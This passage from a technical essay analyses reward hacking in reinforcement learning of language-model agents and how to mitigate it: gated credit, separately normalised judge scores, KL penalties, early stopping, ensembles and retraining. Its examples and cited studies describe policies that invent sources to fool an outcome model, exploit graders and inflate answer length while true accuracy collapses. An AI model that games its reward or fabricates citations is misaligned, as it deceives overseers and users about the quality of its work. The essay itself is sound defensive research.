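Inside a gate, each step should get only its own gain, not the sum of the gains from that step onwards. In a failed attempt, that sum is minus the prediction before the step, so it doesn't depend on what the step did. If the bridge attempt had ended in a wrong answer, the credits before rescaling would be +0.15, −0.05, +0.30 and −0.60, so the useful searches would keep their positive credit and the final answer would get a large negative one.

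### Normalising the two signals separately

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, use a learned score in the opposite place, among answers that the checker has passed. A 20-billion-parameter language model compares each correct solution with a reference solution and gives it 0, 0.5 or 1 for its reasoning. If $o_i$ is the checker's verdict and $s_i$ the judge's score, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{o_i-\mu_o}{\sigma_o}+\mathbb 1[o_i=1]\,\frac{s_i-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

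where $\mu_o$ and $\sigma_o$ cover all the attempts, while $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ cover only the correct ones. A wrong answer can't gain anything from the judge, and a group in which every answer is right still has something to teach.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with both outcome rewards and a judge's score reached 51.3% on the OlympiadBench competition problems. With outcome rewards alone, it peaked at 46.3% and declined to 43.0%. With the judge's score alone, it reached 44.0%, then began writing very long answers. Its accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 updates, while the reward rose to its maximum. Multiplying the two signals before a single normalisation prevented this collapse, but the model reached only 46.7%.

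Replacing the judge's scores with random ones did worse than rewarding outcomes alone, so the benefit didn't come merely from scoring correct answers differently. When length was rewarded among correct answers, performance peaked at 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. The judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 94.6% of a sample of 332 correct answers.

The group size affects how much harm the judge's mistakes can do. With eight attempts, as in the main experiments, a correct answer always gets a higher advantage than a wrong one. With 16, it can get a lower one. Suppose ten answers are right, and the judge scores nine of them 1 and the tenth 0.5. The tenth gets an advantage of about −2.2 and each wrong answer about −1.3, so training discourages that correct answer more than the wrong ones. Giving the judge's term a smaller weight prevents this, although halving the weight lowered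 results by about 3 points in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

In the bridge example, a judge of this kind could also be instructed to mark down an answer that gives one of the two opening dates without mentioning the other, which the checker can't detect.

### Shrinking the learned term

Giving the learned term a small weight seems the simplest precaution, but GRPO's rescaling can cancel it. When every attempt in a group fails, the only differences are in the learned rewards $w s_i$, and

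$$\frac{w s_i-w\bar s}{w\,\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

If the designer multiplies the learned term by its weight before rescaling it, a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 1. To keep the term's influence small, the designer has to rescale it first and then multiply by the weight.

The weight can also fall during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that received a learned reward for each turn. When the weight on this reward was fixed, the agent used up its turns on actions that scored well, and 44.1% of its attempts were cut off before it delivered a result, compared with 0.3% for outcome-only training. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely fixed this. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training. On a fourth type, it improved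 on the untrained model by 0.141, while outcome-only training improved on it by 0.050.

Lowering a scorer's weight during training is suitable when the scorer helps the policy reach its first successes but harms it later. But the schedule was based on the fixed-weight run, in which the outcome reward began to decline after update 30, so a new task would probably need its own trial run.

### What a KL penalty buys

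A KL penalty subtracts β times the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. If $\pi_0(a)$ is how often the starting policy makes attempts of kind $a$, and $r(a)$ is their reward, the best policy under the penalty is

$$\pi(a)\propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting policy answers the bridge question carefully 20% of the time, with a 0.60 chance of success. One time in 1,000 it invents a source, which as before has a true chance of success of 0.05 and a predicted chance of 0.95. The rest of the time it answers carelessly, with a 0.10 chance of success. The predictions for careful and careless answers are accurate, and the predicted chance of success is the whole reward.

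| β | Careful attempts | Invented sources | Predicted success | True success | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.4% | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 74% | 2% | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 84% | 14% | 0.64 | 0.51 | 1.81 |
| 0.05 | 15% | 85% | 0.90 | 0.13 | 5.66 |
| No penalty | 0% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 6.91 |

The penalty works here because careful work was common to begin with and inventing a source was rare, so a shift towards inventing sources raises the KL divergence more. If the two had been equally common, no value of β would have made careful work more likely than inventing a source. The right β also depends on the size of the error, which the designer doesn't know.

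Too strong a penalty prevents most learning, as in the row for β = 0.5. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports the same effect on coding tasks with an exploitable grader. Without regularisation, the trained model exploited the grader up to 49.8% of the time. Increasing the KL penalty suppressed the exploit but also kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's, so most of the benefit of training was lost.

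With heavy-tailed errors, no β is large enough. The highest penalised reward that any policy can reach is

$$\beta\,\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

and when the reward has a heavy upper tail, this is infinite for every β. The designer has to bound the reward itself. Kwa and colleagues warn that the bound must apply to each attempt. If the designer squashes only the *average* reward and keeps the KL penalty, nearly optimal policies can still be no better than the starting one.

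### Stopping early

A designer can use early stopping without a theory of the scorer's errors. The designer saves checkpoints often, measures true success on separate tasks, and keeps the checkpoint from before true success declines. This works for any kind of tail in the error distribution, provided that someone can measure true success.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured score tends to overstate how good it is. If 20 equally good checkpoints are each tested on about 200 tasks, with independent measurement errors of 3.5 points, the highest-scoring one will look 6.6 points better than it is, on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint on a second set of tasks gives an unbiased estimate. Stopping early also gives up whatever the policy would have learned later under a better reward. Tan and colleagues' outcome-only run peaked at update 750, while the run with both signals was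 still improving after update 1,000.

### Ensembles, and why a shared error survives

An ensemble combines the predictions of several outcome models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three rules from 2024 for combining them: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Early studies found that ensembles often reduced over-optimisation, but Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that they did not remove errors shared by every model.

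The table shows how the rules behave when four models score three states of the bridge question.

| State | True chance | Four predictions | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the misspelling | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.28, 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| After an unusual but good search | 0.60 | 0.65, 0.58, 0.30, 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| After inventing a source | 0.05 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

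All three rules reduce the damage when one model overrates the misspelling. The minimum and the variance penalty are conservative, so they also undervalue the unusual search. None of the rules helps with the invented source, because all four models were trained on similar data and learned to associate precise citations with right answers.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this in general terms. Let each model's error be a shared part $c$ plus an independent part $u_j$ of its own. With $J$ models, the error of the mean has variance

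$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}$$

Adding models shrinks only the second term. Disagreement between the models depends only on the $u_j$, so it can be low even where the shared error is large. Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared error can't be identified from the scores alone. Four models can all predict 0.95 whether the true chance is 0.95 or 0.05, and only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases.

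In practice, the models share a large part of their error. If the errors have an average correlation of ρ, then $J$ models are equivalent to $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language-model judges were equivalent to 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas if their errors had been independent, we would expect less than one such item in the whole test. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

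Afrin and Shihab also tested the rules on school mathematics problems, using five models to choose among 32 attempts by a very weak policy. Using a single model gave a right answer on 7.5% of the problems, compared with 10.0% for the mean and 10.8% for both the minimum and an uncertainty penalty. A perfect judge would have reached about 37%. With only 120 test problems, the differences between the combining rules could easily be due to chance.

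When two models' predictions are combined by taking the lower value, it matters whether this is done before or after computing step gains. Suppose one model predicts 0.20, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.60 while another predicts 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.55. If we take the lower *prediction* in each state, the gains still telescope and total 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. If we take the lower *gain* at each step, the gains are +0.10, −0.05 and +0.15, which total 0.20. The second method deducts reward at every step where the models disagree about the gain, so it encourages the agent to stop early.

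### Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour and different training

An uncertainty penalty can be based on how unusual a response is, rather than on disagreement between ensemble members. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lowers the reward when a response's internal representation in the reward model lies far from those of the starting policy's responses. This can catch an error that every ensemble member shares if the behaviour looks unusual. It may miss an invented source that looks like an ordinary citation, and it may penalise a new and better way of searching.

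*A Unifying Lens* proposes a reward model that outputs a distribution instead of one number, which can be used to compute a cautious reward. A model that is confidently wrong will output a narrow distribution around the wrong value, so this approach has the same weakness as an ensemble.

Training the scorer differently can change when and how the policy exploits it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared a scorer trained on human labels with one trained without them, and exploitation began substantially later with the unsupervised scorer. The paper then trained a third scorer in the ordinary way on labels that the unsupervised one had produced. With this third scorer, instead of giving trivial replies, the policy wrote its whole solution as one long step, which PURE's models had also done.

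### Retraining on the current policy's attempts

Retraining the reward model adds outside evidence, which an ensemble lacks. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes an experiment with four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter "gold" model labelled the better response in each pair, and a much smaller reward model learned from the labels. A 410-million-parameter policy then trained against the new reward model.

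In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Nothing the researchers changed removed over-optimisation completely.

Pooling the labels from every round worked best. Some of that benefit came from having more data, since when the total was fixed, sampling from all rounds was only slightly better than using the newest labels. Averaging the reward models from different rounds didn't clearly beat using the latest one, although averages and minimums both worked much better with 160-million-parameter models than with 70-million-parameter ones.

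The starting point for each round mattered just as much. Policies that restarted from the original model were the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, even with a better reward model. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting partway between the old and new policies, which helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs. Restarting discards earlier progress, but it removes learned faults that a corrected reward may not undo.

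Retraining always lags behind the policy. If the policy invents a source in one attempt in 1,000, a batch of 500 attempts will usually contain no examples. Once the policy invents sources in 14% of attempts, the batch will contain about 70 examples, and the retrained model can learn that such attempts fail. Retraining more often reduces the damage between rounds, but every round needs new true outcomes.

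### When true outcomes are cheap

If the designer already has the right answer to the bridge question, checking an attempt takes almost no compute. The best starting point is a run that uses only outcome rewards and records how often every attempt in a group fails. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time will usually learn from outcome rewards alone, but step gains are worth trying for one that succeeds 1% of the time.

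The designer can first add the predicted changes as exact shaping, with the true result rewarded at the end, a terminal potential of zero and a matching discount factor. If learning is still too slow, crediting each step with its own gain gives a stronger signal, but this needs a gate and a weight that keeps its effect after rescaling and later falls to zero. The designer can retrain the outcome model on fresh outcomes from every batch without extra labelling, and use tests on separate questions to decide when to stop.

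A KL penalty is optional here, as VeriGate and PAPO both trained without one. An ensemble is rarely worth using when a checker can verify the outcome.

An agent may still learn to invent sources on hard questions and then do the same on easier ones, because the gate puts the outcome model in control on exactly the questions the policy never solves. The checker can also be wrong, and none of these remedies corrects the target itself.

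### When true outcomes are rare or late

If nobody has compiled the opening dates and a historian needs a day in the archives to check each answer, most attempts will go unchecked. A gate then has no true result to use for those attempts, so training on them optimises the outcome model's last prediction instead.

The safest choice is to train on similar questions with known answers, and to use the outcome model on new questions only to pick the best of a few attempts. Picking the best of four shifts the output distribution by 0.64 nats, and the invented source would appear among the four only 0.4% of the time. The policy isn't trained on the selected attempts, so the error can't grow.

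If the designer has to train on the new questions, the reward should still use true answers for some of them. In PURE's main run, true answers for a tenth of the questions were enough. Freezing the scorer prevents it from drifting, and letting it read only the retrieved evidence prevents the agent from influencing the score with hints in its own words. Using gains in probability as the reward keeps it bounded. The KL penalty should be stronger than the designer would choose with a checker, and a practice run on questions with known answers can suggest how strong to make it. An ensemble is more useful here than in the first case, if its members come from different base models.

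The historian's time for checking answers matters more than any of these settings. A random sample of answers gives a fair estimate of true success but can miss a rare trick. If 2% of attempts invent a source, 20 random checks will miss all of them two times in three. The 20 highest predictions out of 1,000 would almost all be invented sources, because the trick scores 0.95. The designer needs both samples but should keep them separate, because the second can't be used to estimate the average success rate. Disagreement between ensemble members is a poor guide for choosing what to check, because it is lowest where all the members make the same error.

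If outcomes take a month to arrive, a designer who trains continuously only sees results from the policy as it was a month ago, and so learns about an exploit a month after the policy adopted it. The designer can avoid this by working in rounds. In each round, the designer trains the policy briefly, waits for the results, retrains the outcome model on all the data collected so far, and restarts from the original policy. Progress is slower, and an error that all the models share can still go undetected if the behaviour looks ordinary and its scores are high but not the highest.
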